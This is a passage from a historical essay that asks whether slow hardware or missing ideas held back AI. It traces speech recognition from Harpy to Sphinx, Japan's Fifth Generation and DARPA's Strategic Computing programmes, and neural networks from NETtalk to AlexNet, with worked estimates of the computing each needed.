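| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| SDC's system | System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Only Harpy met the target, using less than a tenth of the computing the group had allowed. On the older PDP-10, it needed 80 seconds to process each second of speech, according to KubeDojo. The processing cost about five dollars a sentence.

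Bruce Lowerre, who built Harpy as a doctoral student under Reddy, saved time by doing much of the work in advance. A separate program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of the 1,011 words and rules for how sounds change between words into one network, in which every route spelled out the sounds of a permitted sentence. The network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to build on a KL-10. To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through the network from left to right, compared each stretch of sound with the nodes it could reach next, and kept a running score for each route. At every step it dropped the routes that had fallen too far behind the best one, a technique called beam search. It kept few routes when one was clearly ahead and more when the sound was ambiguous, which slowed it down. It typically compared only about 3 percent of the nodes.

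Harpy supports McCarthy's argument that if researchers knew how to solve a problem, they could show a slow solution on the computers they had. Lowerre did this with Harpy, but the target was narrow. Harpy's test had five speakers, each of whom first recorded 20 to 30 sentences so that the system could adjust to their voice. In a separate test on spoken digits, Harpy got 2 percent of the words wrong with this adjustment and 7 percent when it used one set of sound patterns for 20 speakers.

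But the slow machines did affect the research. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy beat Hearsay-II partly because it was efficient enough to search more possibilities, and partly because its developers had debugged and tuned it much more, which its low computing needs made easier. If each sentence lasted 2.6 seconds, the average in Hearsay-II's tests, Harpy's 184 test sentences would have taken under 11 hours on the older PDP-10, and HWIM's 124 would have taken more than five days. BBN could not have run many such tests before the deadline.

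Reddy gave a similar explanation for the field as a whole. A designer had to make 10 to 15 decisions, each with 3 to 10 reasonable options, which made a million to a hundred million possible systems. The decisions affected one another, so nobody could judge one without building a complete system around it. He thought this directly caused the slow progress, and his group dealt with it by building a series of throw-away systems and keeping the best parts of each. Reddy, who had made trial and error work on a slow computer, was making the same argument about it as Moravec.

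### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

One of the throw-away systems was Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. It used a hidden Markov model, the method behind most speech recognition for the next three decades.

The program looks for the sequence of words W that is most probable given the recorded sound A. By Bayes' rule, that is the W with the largest value of

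P(W) × P(A | W).

P(W) is the probability that someone would say the words W, and P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce the sound A. Erman and colleagues give "tell Bob" and "till Bob" as phrases that a machine can easily confuse. Suppose the sound fits "till" slightly better, with P(A | W) at 0.03 against 0.02 for "tell", but people are ten times as likely to say "tell" there, with P(W) at 0.01 against 0.001. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0002 for "tell" and 0.00003 for "till", so the program chooses "tell".

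To calculate P(A | W), the model treats a word as a chain of states, each standing for part of a sound. Every hundredth of a second the speaker either stays in the same state or moves to the next, with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own probabilities of producing different sounds. The states are hidden in the sense that the program has only the sound and must work out which states produced it. Trying every sequence of states would take exponential time, but it isn't necessary. The program needs only the best route to each state s at each moment t:

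best(t, s) = P(sound at t | s) × the largest value of best(t − 1, r) × P(r → s),

where r ranges over the states that lead to s. Any route through s can use the best way of getting there, so the program can forget the rest.

The work is therefore proportional to the number of states, and this is why faster computers help so much. Take a network of 15,000 states, and suppose that updating one of them takes 50 instructions. With 100 updates a second, the program needs

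15,000 × 50 × 100 = 75 million instructions per second of speech,

not counting the analysis of the sound itself. A machine ten times as fast can handle about ten times as many states, and so a much larger vocabulary.

The model also needs thousands of probabilities, which it can learn from recordings and their transcripts. The training procedure, called forward-backward, starts from rough guesses. It uses them to work out how probable each state is at each moment of each recording, then replaces each guess with the average that these probabilities imply, and repeats. No round makes the recordings less probable under the model. The mathematician Leonard Baum and his colleagues had published this method by 1970, before ARPA's programme started.

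Dragon got about half its sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for Carnegie Mellon's earlier system, Hearsay-I, but it was 5 to 10 times slower. For Harpy, Lowerre kept Dragon's single network, dropped the probabilities of moving between states, and replaced the complete search with a beam search. The shortcut was the right decision for a 1976 deadline on a PDP-10, but it took Carnegie Mellon away from the method that eventually prevailed. This is one of the clearer signs that slow machines influenced what researchers built.

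### What IBM and Sphinx gained from data

IBM kept using probabilities. From 1972, Frederick Jelinek ran a speech group there, without ARPA funding, that estimated its models from data instead of writing linguistic rules. The group also developed a measure of how hard a recognition task is, called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the program has to choose from. Vocabulary size is a poor guide to difficulty because a strict grammar may allow only a few words at each point. The language in Harpy's 1,011-word test had a perplexity of only about 4.5.

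The group needed text as well as recordings, because P(W) usually comes from counting how often words follow one another. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 125 billion possible three-word sequences, and most of them never occur even in a large collection of text. According to KubeDojo, Robert Mercer, one of Jelinek's colleagues, summed up the group's experience in 1985 as "There is no data like more data". By the mid-1980s the group's Tangora system took dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words. Its earlier versions used mainframes, which other speech laboratories seldom had to themselves, and later ones ran on a personal computer with added signal-processing boards.

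Carnegie Mellon tried both approaches in the 1980s. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy describes one project in which experts looked for features of speech that stay the same from speaker to speaker, and another that combined human knowledge with statistical learning. The statistical project produced Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee built for his doctorate and demonstrated in 1987. Reddy called it the first system to accurately recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from any speaker. It recognised about 94 percent of the words on a task with a 997-word vocabulary and a perplexity of 60. Sphinx made more errors than Harpy, but on a much harder task and with speakers it had not been trained on. Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose HWIM had missed the 1976 target, had also turned to hidden Markov models by then.

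Sphinx learned from about 4,200 sentences by 105 speakers. At three seconds each, that is three and a half hours of speech, or 1.26 million hundredths of a second. If a sentence has about 100 states and each update takes 50 instructions, one round of training takes

1.26 million × 100 × 50 = 6.3 billion instructions,

which is under two hours at one MIPS. Lee's models were more elaborate than this and took several times longer, and he trained many versions. Even so, a patient laboratory could have trained such a model on a computer of the late 1970s. Storage would have been a problem, because the recordings take up about 400 megabytes at 16,000 measurements a second and two bytes each, more than a large disk drive held in 1976. The larger obstacle was that nobody had recorded and transcribed 105 people reading the same kind of material.

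The 1971 group had anticipated this. According to KubeDojo, the group asked in its report for public recordings of known structure, so that researchers could compare systems and learn from their failures. ARPA, by then called DARPA, let the work lapse after 1976. It restarted the work in the mid-1980s with shared recordings and regular tests, and that effort produced Sphinx.

Sphinx came too early to fit Moravec's account well. He dated the thaw to about 1990, but the biggest step toward speaker-independent recognition came three years earlier, while most researchers still had machines of a few MIPS. Faster computers mattered more for what came next. By Moravec's figures, the Sphinx II of 1992 had 115 MIPS in all, more than 300 times the speed of the PDP-10 in Harpy's tests and close to what the 1971 group had assumed for 1976. With that power, it handled several thousand words from any English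 speaker. *A Real Time Connected Speech Recognition System Using Hidden Markov Models* (1989) describes a personal computer with a parallel processor that kept up with the speaker on a 132-word airline reservation task. Its makers advertised that customers could add processing power as the vocabulary grew, which one would expect from a method whose computation is proportional to the number of states.

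The hardware, the recordings and the training method each made the others more useful. Harpy's small vocabulary could not have used hundreds of hours of speech, and Sphinx II could not have learned its much larger set of probabilities from 30 sentences. This also gives some support to the missing-knowledge view, since the recordings supplied knowledge of how people talk, although no expert had to write it down.

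After the thaw, machines still recognised speech less accurately than people. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners, even on clear recordings of text read aloud. The gap narrowed mainly after 2010, when researchers put neural networks into speech recognisers.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

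ARPA's speech programme set a task and let contractors choose the computer. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry did roughly the reverse with a project to build machines that would perform logical inference very fast. *Aim of the Project*, from the project's research institute, ICOT, describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the central function of future computers.

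A logical inference here means one use of a rule. For example, a program with the rule "x is mortal if x is human" makes one inference when it replaces the question "Is Socrates mortal?" with "Is Socrates human?" Computers in the early 1980s could make roughly 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the project's planners wanted at least 100 million.

The Fifth Generation project was generously funded. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports funding of 54.15 billion yen ($416.5 million) and about 100 young engineers. Hundreds more worked on the project at the computer companies.

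By 1992 the parallel inference machines had reached the target, running at about 150 million inferences a second. The planners had estimated that one inference took at least 100 ordinary instructions, which would make this equivalent to 15,000 MIPS or more, over a hundred times what Sphinx II had that year. The comparison overstates the machines' speed, because engineers usually measured inference speed on very simple programs, such as one that joins two lists. Still, few AI researchers had so much computing power for reasoning programs, so the project is a fair test of how much speed alone helps such programs.

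The faster machines did little for the project's applications, most of which remained demonstrations. The German computer scientist Bibel (1992), who visited the project as an outside evaluator, gave a favourable account in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. But he praised the use of logic as a common framework for designing hardware and software, and the large gains in speed from parallelism, which are achievements in computer engineering rather than solutions to problems in AI. The clearest exception was mathematics, where the project's theorem prover helped to settle some open questions about finite quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure. The rules there were exact and complete, and the remaining work was a long search that could run on many processors at once.

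The return was poor mostly because the number of possibilities in a search grows exponentially with depth. Going from 100,000 to 150 million inferences a second is a 1,500-fold gain, but with ten choices at each step it lets a program look only about three steps further ahead. Faster inference also did not speed up the writing of rules.

Moravec could fairly say that the planners had sped up logic, which he thought was the smaller part of intelligence. The project's end also fits his complaint about special-purpose machines. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, the institute gave its software away, and a follow-on project from 1993 moved its main programming language to ordinary Unix computers. The institute closed in 1995.

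### Strategic Computing

The American reply, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, began in 1983. It was meant to produce faster chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and to demonstrate them in three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years. They concluded that the programme produced technical successes but never machine intelligence, and that nobody solved the problem of coordinating so many interdependent projects.

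The programme supported several machines, including the Connection Machine, which did the work of two desktop workstations when Moravec used it, and Carnegie Mellon's Warp, a row of ten processors with a combined peak of 100 million FLOP per second. In theory, the Warp was about 700 times as fast as a VAX-11/780 at the arithmetic that images, sound and neural networks need.

Rule-based programs could not use that kind of power. Anoop Gupta, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, studied how much faster they would run on parallel computers and found a gain of only about tenfold, however many processors the computer had. When an expert system applies a rule, it changes a few facts, and only a few other rules depend on those facts, so there is little for a thousand processors to do. This difficulty is more specific than the lack of knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum insisted on, and it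 made much of the programme's hardware unsuitable for the kind of AI that attracted most of the money in the 1980s.

The self-driving vehicle did better than its cancellation suggests. It followed a test road in Colorado at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changing light confused it. On Moravec's scale, which matches computer speed to what robots can see, the vehicle came a few years too early. Its planners had asked for far more computing power but did not get it into the vehicle in time. It is hard to tell whether that would have been enough, because the programs that later drove long distances were also better.

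The same programme paid for the revival of speech research, which allows a rough comparison between branches of AI funded by one agency over the same years. Speech researchers had a method whose computing needs grew in proportion to the task, recordings to learn from, and an error rate that showed whether a change had helped. They made steady progress on fairly ordinary workstations. The builders of the pilot's assistant and the battle manager had expert systems and no comparable supply of examples. Recognising a sentence is a much smaller job than advising a pilot, so the comparison is imperfect. But it is hard to argue that the second group fell behind for lack of faster machines, because their programs could not use the fastest machines the programme produced.

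In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau used the Warp at Carnegie Mellon for a purpose its sponsors had not planned. He trained a neural network on it to steer the Navlab van from camera images, without writing any rules for what a road looks like.

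## Neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s

Pomerleau trained his steering network by backpropagation, which researchers still use, so the early networks are a good test of Moravec's claim. The hardware-first view is right about them if they fell short mainly because slow computers kept them small, but the missing-ideas view has a good case if they fell short because researchers set them up badly.

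The early networks shared one layout. The first layer of units holds the input, such as the pixels of an image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, called weights, and adds the results. It then applies an activation function, a curve that converts the sum into the unit's output. The last layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are called hidden layers.

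### Five networks and their computers

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) presented NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. It takes in seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. It was trained on 1,024 words of a child's recorded conversation and got 95 percent of the sounds right after 50 passes. It got 78 percent right on another 439 words from the same child. In a separate test on the 1,000 most common English words, a version with 120 hidden units reached 98 percent, while a network with no hidden units got no higher than 82 percent.

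Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks, and that a network with a seven-letter window could train in a few days. Their speed figures agree with this. A VAX-11/780 processed about two letters a second in a network of 10,000 weights, or 20,000 connections a second. Fifty passes through 1,024 words of about five letters each come to some 250,000 letters, so training took

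250,000 letters × 18,629 weights ÷ 20,000 per second ≈ 233,000 seconds,

or 2.7 days. They also tried slightly larger networks, and each did a little better. A window of eleven letters raised accuracy from 95 to 97.5 percent, and a second hidden layer helped with unfamiliar words. Within the range they could afford to test, then, slow computers were costing them a few percentage points.

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes, using 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*). With a separate weight from every pixel to every hidden unit, the network would have had far more weights than so few images could determine. The group instead used convolution, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image to detect a feature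 such as a short stroke. The network had about 64,000 connections but only 9,760 separate weights. Convolution therefore reduced the data needed more than the computing, since the computer still had to process every connection.

Training the network took 23 passes through the training data and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, and the network misread 5 percent of 2,007 test digits. In a follow-up that added printed digits, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) noted that some of the images were ambiguous, impossible to classify or wrongly labelled, so no reader could have classified them all correctly.

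Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a driving network with 1,217 input units, which took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, 29 hidden units, and 46 output units, nearly all of which stood for different steering directions. Photographing enough real roads in every kind of light would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 images of artificial roads. Training the network on forty passes through these images took half an hour on the Warp. The network then steered the Navlab van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program drove the same path about as accurately and twice as fast, but his colleagues had spent many months writing and tuning it. It also needed the Warp to drive, while the trained network ran on an ordinary Sun computer.

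A few years later, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a much faster method. Drawing the artificial roads for the earlier network had taken six hours on a Sun-4, and that network did badly on bends sharper than the ones it had trained on. Pomerleau instead trained a network while a person drove, with the camera image as input and the driver's steering as the correct answer. Because a good driver never shows how to recover from a mistake, a program made 14 shifted copies of each image, as if the van had drifted to one side, and adjusted the steering to match. The new network had five hidden units and learned in about five minutes on a Sun-4. It drove at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, on dirt tracks, cycle paths and a highway.

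The original training took about 1.8 billion updates and the new training about 50 million, counting one update per connection per image. Better data collection cut the computation 35-fold and made the Warp unnecessary.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon network built by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, needed no collected data because it learned by playing against itself. The network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and in training it always chose the move with the best estimate. After each move, the program adjusted the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result. In 1992 Tesauro reported that the number of games needed and the time per game both grew in proportion to the network's size, so training time grew with the square of the size. The smallest networks trained in several hours on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. The largest,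 with 40 hidden units, took two weeks and 200,000 games. A later version had 80 hidden units, some hand-made inputs and 1.5 million games of training, which would have taken about 30 weeks at the 1992 speed. It lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

LeCun's group kept enlarging its digit reader. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, described LeNet-5 in 1998. The program learned from 60,000 digits in MNIST, a collection that became the standard test for such programs, and misread 0.95 percent of 10,000 new digits. Adding distorted copies of the digits to the training set lowered the error rate to 0.8 percent.

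| Network | Weights | Training examples | Computer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) | 18,629 | 1,024 words | VAX-11/780 | A few days |
| ALVINN (1988) | About 36,600 | 1,200 drawn road images | Warp | Half an hour |
| LeCun's digit reader (1989) | 9,760 | 7,291 images | Sun-4/260 | 3 days |
| TD-Gammon (1992) | About 8,000 | 200,000 games against itself | IBM RS/6000 | 2 weeks |
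| LeNet-5 (1998) | 60,000 | 60,000 images | One processor of a Silicon Graphics server | 2 to 3 days |

LeNet-5 used about 38 times as much computation as the 1989 digit reader but took no longer to train. Researchers seem to have decided how long they were willing to wait and then built the largest network that would train in that time. If so, faster machines led directly to larger networks, as Moravec would expect.

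The dates fit Moravec's account less well. He dated the switch from hand-made to learned detectors in reading programs to when computers passed 100 MIPS, but in 1989 LeCun's group had a program that learned its own detectors on a workstation of about 10 MIPS.

### Networks on supercomputers

Some groups had far faster machines for training networks. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, complained that slow simulators had hampered attempts to build larger networks, and used NETtalk to compare several computers. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) programmed the GF11, an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors, of which 356 were working. The training times below are calculated from each machine's speed and the 4.7 billion connection updates in NETtalk's 50 passes.

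| Computer | Connections processed per second | Time to train NETtalk |
|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | 20,000 | 2.7 days |
| Ridge 32, roughly equal to the VAX | 50,000 | 26 hours |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 million | 43 minutes |
| Connection Machine CM-1, 16,000 processors | 2.6 million | 30 minutes |
| Warp | 17 million | Under 5 minutes |
| GF11 | 900 million | 5 seconds |

Blelloch and Rosenberg, who wrote the Connection Machine program, ran into the same difficulty Moravec had. They reported in *Network learning on the connection machine* that the main obstacle to going faster was communication between processors, not processor speed.

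The Warp cost about $350,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford, and it made larger experiments possible. An early version of the driving network had 105,084 connections and trained for 40 passes on about 50,000 drawn images. This took three and a half hours on the Warp and would have taken seven weeks on the Ridge.

But the supercomputers led to no great advance. The GF11 cut the training time of a network that pronounces English from three days to five seconds, but the network's pronunciation did not improve. In 1989 there were few larger problems to run on the machine, partly because nobody had data such as a million labelled photographs. Access was also scarce, since the GF11 was a single experimental machine that IBM had built for physics. Its speed shows that neural networks were not limited to one MIPS at the end of the 1980s, and that hardware alone did not make them succeed.

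### The 1989 digit reader on a 2022 laptop

Karpathy (2022), who had led Tesla's work on computer vision, repeated LeCun's 1989 experiment to find out how much of the progress since then had come from better methods. The original training run took three days, and his laptop did it in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. He then made changes to the training method one at a time, keeping each as he added the next, without changing the size of the network. Finally, he tried more data.

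| Version | Passes | Test error | Digits misread out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result of 1989 | 23 | 5.00% | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Error measure designed for sorting into classes | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and a new activation function | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |
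| 1989 methods with 50,000 images | 100 | 2.74% | 54 |
| Newer methods with 50,000 images | – | 1.25% | 24 |

Dropout switches off some units at random at each step, so the network cannot come to depend on a few of them.

Newer methods alone cut the error by about 60 percent in a network of the same size. Seven times as much data cut it by a third without any new method, and the two together cut it by 70 percent. Adding the data to the newer methods reduced the number of misread digits from 32 to 24, a difference small enough to be chance. Karpathy reported the test error after every change, and if he used it to decide which changes to keep, the results slightly overstate the benefit of the newer methods.

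This is good evidence for the missing-ideas view. Someone with Karpathy's knowledge could have built a much better digit reader on LeCun's Sun workstation, though the work would have been slow. He estimates that the best of the newer versions would have needed almost 12 days on that machine, and the four successful steps together nearly four weeks. He also tried ideas that did not help, but each took him 90 seconds or a few minutes instead of several days. A person in 1989 would first have had to find out which changes worked, as with the chess programs.

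Training on more data would also have taken more computing time. Karpathy mentioned the cost of labelling but not this extra time. A hundred passes through 50,000 images is 30 times as much work as the original run, so it would have taken the Sun workstation three months.

Karpathy did not train a larger network, but he thought that further gains would require one, and that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer. LeNet-5, which had six times as many weights as the 1989 network and used larger images and the methods of its own day, misread 0.95 percent of its test digits. Karpathy's small network, trained with 1989 methods on almost as many digits, misread 2.74 percent. The two tests used different digits and image sizes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a larger network reduced errors about as much as three decades of better methods did in a small one.

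### Obstacles other than hardware

Networks with many hidden layers were hard to train at any speed. Backpropagation sends an error signal from the output back through the layers and changes each weight in proportion to the signal that arrives. In a simple chain of units, each step back changes the signal as follows:

signal one layer back = signal × weight × slope of the activation function.

NETtalk and many other networks of the time used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Training sends an error signal backward through the network, and with weights of 1 this signal shrinks to a quarter of its size or less at each layer. At most about a thousandth of it is left after five layers and a millionth after ten, so the first layers hardly learn even though the last ones learn at full speed.

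Larger weights do not stop the signal from shrinking, because they also produce large sums, at which the slope is smaller. If the slope stayed at 0.25, a weight of 8 would double the signal at each layer and make it a thousand times too large after ten. But at a sum of 4 the slope is only 0.018, so the signal still shrinks. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and researchers now call it the vanishing gradient.

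Faster hardware helps a little with this. If the first layer of a ten-layer network learns a million times too slowly, a computer a million times faster can in principle make up for it, but a twenty-layer network would need one a trillion times faster. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised the thesis, later wrote that the graphics processors of the 2010s were about a million times faster than the desktop computers of the early 1990s. He thought they could push the error signal a few layers further back without really solving the problem. In 1997 he and Hochreiter published a network design with memory cells that pass the signal back undiminished for hundreds of steps. It ran on the computers of the time, but its great successes in speech recognition and translation came more than a decade later, with much more data and computing power.

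The vanishing gradient explains why adding layers to early networks such as NETtalk, ALVINN and TD-Gammon could not improve them much. It does not explain the limits of most early networks as they were built. These three, for example, had a single hidden layer, so their error signals passed back through few layers.

Poor starting weights made deep networks even harder to train. Training has to start from random weights, because hidden units with identical weights would all learn the same thing. Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew NETtalk's starting weights between −0.3 and 0.3. Only seven of its 203 inputs were active at once, so a hidden unit's sum was typically about 0.5, where the sigmoid is steep. With 1,000 active inputs, the same range would give sums of about 5.5, where the slope is 0.004 and a unit learns very slowly. Units with more inputs therefore need smaller starting weights. According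 to Karpathy, LeCun's group already adjusted for this in some form in 1989, but the practice became general only after Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out a good rule in 2010.

The sigmoid itself was a poor choice for deep networks. The rectified linear unit, which most researchers adopted in the 2010s, gives zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Its slope is 1 wherever the unit is active, so it does not shrink the signal, and it is simpler to compute than the sigmoid. Yet when Karpathy put it into the 1989 network without other changes, he got no substantial improvement, and he noted that several other modern inventions matter only in much larger networks. This complicates the missing-ideas view, because some of the missing ideas solve problems that researchers would not have met until they had computers fast enough to train large networks.

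Data was scarce too. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalled that data was expensive because nobody could gather it from the internet. A few thousand examples counted as a large collection, and a big network trained on so few tends to memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

Researchers had a good alternative for small collections of data. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also at Bell Laboratories, published the support vector machine in its standard form in 1995. Of all the boundaries that separate two groups of examples, such as images of threes and images of eights, a support vector machine finds the one that leaves the widest gap on both sides. This problem has a single best solution, so the result does not depend on random starting weights, and the user has only a few settings to choose. On MNIST, a good support vector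 machine misread about 1.1 percent of the digits, compared with 0.95 percent for LeNet-5, and both misread 0.8 percent when trained on distorted copies.

Preferring the simpler support vector machine was reasonable in the 1990s, but training one usually involves comparing examples in pairs. LeCun's 7,291 digits form 27 million pairs, and a million images form 500 billion. The computation for one pass of backpropagation increases only in proportion to the number of examples, so the advantage shifted to neural networks as datasets grew.

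The field lost researchers when neural networks went out of fashion. According to the oral history, LeCun called the years that followed a "black period" in which others mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002. Those who continued often had to write their own software. LeCun and Léon Bottou had built a simulator in Lisp before they could train the 1989 network, whereas Karpathy used a free library that computes the backward pass automatically. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) wrote that both hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

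In talks in the 2010s, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, said that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusion from its early disappointments. He attributed the disappointments to labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, stupidly chosen starting weights and the wrong activation function.

Hinton's figures for data and computers are linked. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a thousand times more examples and a thousand times more connections need a million times more computation. Laboratories already had the hardware to correct the faults in the starting weights and the activation function, which took a few lines of code. On Hinton's account, the hardware-first view is right about the largest obstacle, but researchers who fixed only the hardware would still have had trouble with deep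 networks.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

In 2010, Dan Cireşan and three colleagues at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, came close to changing only the hardware. They trained networks on MNIST by the old method, without convolution, rectified linear units or the layer-by-layer preparation that Hinton and others had recommended for deep networks since 2006. Their activation function was an S-shaped curve, and they drew all the starting weights from one narrow range. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, 200 times as many as LeNet-5. They distorted the 60,000 training digits afresh on every pass, so the network almost never received the same image twice.

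A neural network trained for about five days on a graphics card, a part made for video games, misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, a record low. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor, which would have needed over six months for the same training. At the speed it reached on his digit reader, LeCun's 1989 workstation would have taken about 200 days for a single pass through the training data, and the training required hundreds of passes.

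This is the clearest evidence that lack of computing power had held neural networks back, because little else was new. Researchers had known the training method since 1986 and had long trained networks on distorted digits. The network also beat more complex designs, although many researchers had believed that plain backpropagation could not train so many layers.

Cireşan's group set the record by only a handful of images, since earlier programs had misread 39 or 40 of the same digits. The improvement among plain networks is a fairer measure. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft had trained one with a single hidden layer, also on distorted digits, and it misread 70. Larger size and greater depth had therefore halved the error. But Simard's group also trained a convolutional network on an ordinary processor, and it misread only 40. They had thus achieved most of the same gain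 with a better design, seven years before Cireşan's group did so with a graphics card.

At 900 million connections a second, the GF11 would have taken about 13 minutes to train Cireşan's network on all 60,000 digits once and under five days to do so 500 times, roughly as long as the graphics card took. The estimate is optimistic, because the GF11 was faster when it processed many examples between changes to the weights, and Cireşan's group changed them after every digit. Still, at least one computer of 1989 was probably fast enough to reach the record. Nobody using it had 60,000 digits or much reason to expect that a network of 12 million weights would learn anything from them. Cireşan's group needed a machine of that speed on their own desks, for a few hundred dollars, so that they could try one network after another.

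The result is also weak evidence about harder tasks. The images of digits were small, centred and grey, and fell into only ten classes. Even on digits, a version with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five. When AlexNet won the main photograph-recognition contest two years later, it used graphics cards together with convolution, rectified linear units, dropout and over a million labelled images.

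### Language models on old computers

ALVINN could learn on the Warp and drive using a Sun workstation because running a trained network takes far less computation than training it. Recent demonstrations with language models show this difference much more clearly.

In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI models on ordinary devices, ran several language models on a Windows 98 computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. The smallest had 260,000 weights and wrote simple children's stories at about 39 word-pieces a second, faster than people read. A model with 15 million weights produced about one word-piece a second. A version of Meta's Llama with a billion weights took nearly two minutes per word-piece, too slow to use.

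The company had not trained any of these models on the old computer. The two small ones had learned on modern graphics processors from a collection of stories totalling roughly 400 million word-pieces. Training costs about three times as much per word-piece as running. For the model with 15 million weights, a single pass through the stories on the Pentium would take

400 million × 3 ÷ 1 per second = 1.2 billion seconds,

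or about 38 years. The smallest model would need about a year. And a laboratory of 1998 could not have obtained the stories, because much larger language models had written them.

Computers of the 1970s can also train neural networks, if the networks are small enough. NETtalk, for example, was trained on a VAX-11/780, a computer that went on sale in 1977. More recently, a hobbyist wrote a program that trains a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a PDP-11 minicomputer from the mid-1970s. The network has 1,216 weights and learns within minutes to reverse a row of eight digits. The transformer would therefore have worked on the machines of Moravec's student days, but only on a toy problem.

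The smallest of the story-writing models needs only about a megabyte of memory, which a VAX had. At NETtalk's speed, a VAX could generate about one word-piece every four seconds. Each training pass through the stories would take over 160 years. A laboratory in 1977 could have used the model to write short stories if it had been given the trained weights, but it could not have trained the model on its own computers.

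## Deep learning since 2012 and the bitter lesson

In 2010 Cireşan's group used a graphics card to train a network with plain backpropagation to recognize digits in small grey images. Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used two graphics cards to train a network on photographs. Their network, AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5.

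AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had paid people over the internet to label. The organisers of a yearly contest released about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories and scored programs on new ones. A program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if the right one was not among them. The Toronto team's best entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team. That entry used extra photographs, but without them the Toronto team's error rate was still only 16.4 percent.

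Processing one photograph used about 720 million connections, because convolution applies the same weights at many positions. The team passed through the photographs about 90 times, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (7.2 × 10⁸ connections) × (1.2 × 10⁶ images) × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards that sold for roughly $500 each. A 500-MIPS computer of 1998 would have needed 30 years, even if it performed one floating-point operation per instruction, and IBM's experimental GF11 of 1989 would have needed almost three. No one had a labelled image collection as large as AlexNet's training set before 2009.

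The team's tests give some idea of what the hardware contributed. A version with half as many feature detectors in most layers, which fitted on one graphics processor (GPU), had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. In a trial on smaller images, rectified linear units learned six times faster than an S-shaped activation function, enough to cut a month of training to a week. Without dropout, the network memorised its examples. Krizhevsky and his colleagues nevertheless thought they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

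More computing power alone turned out not to be enough. In 2015 a team at Microsoft compared two networks of the same plain design, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The deeper one used twice as much computation but made more errors, even on the photographs it had trained on. The team then added connections that let signals skip over layers, and the 34-layer network became clearly better than the 18-layer one with the same amount of computation as before. Their contest entry, which used networks of up to 152 layers, brought the error down to 3.6 percent. Researchers would not have needed these connections if their computers had been too slow to train 34 layers.

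### What a fall in error costs

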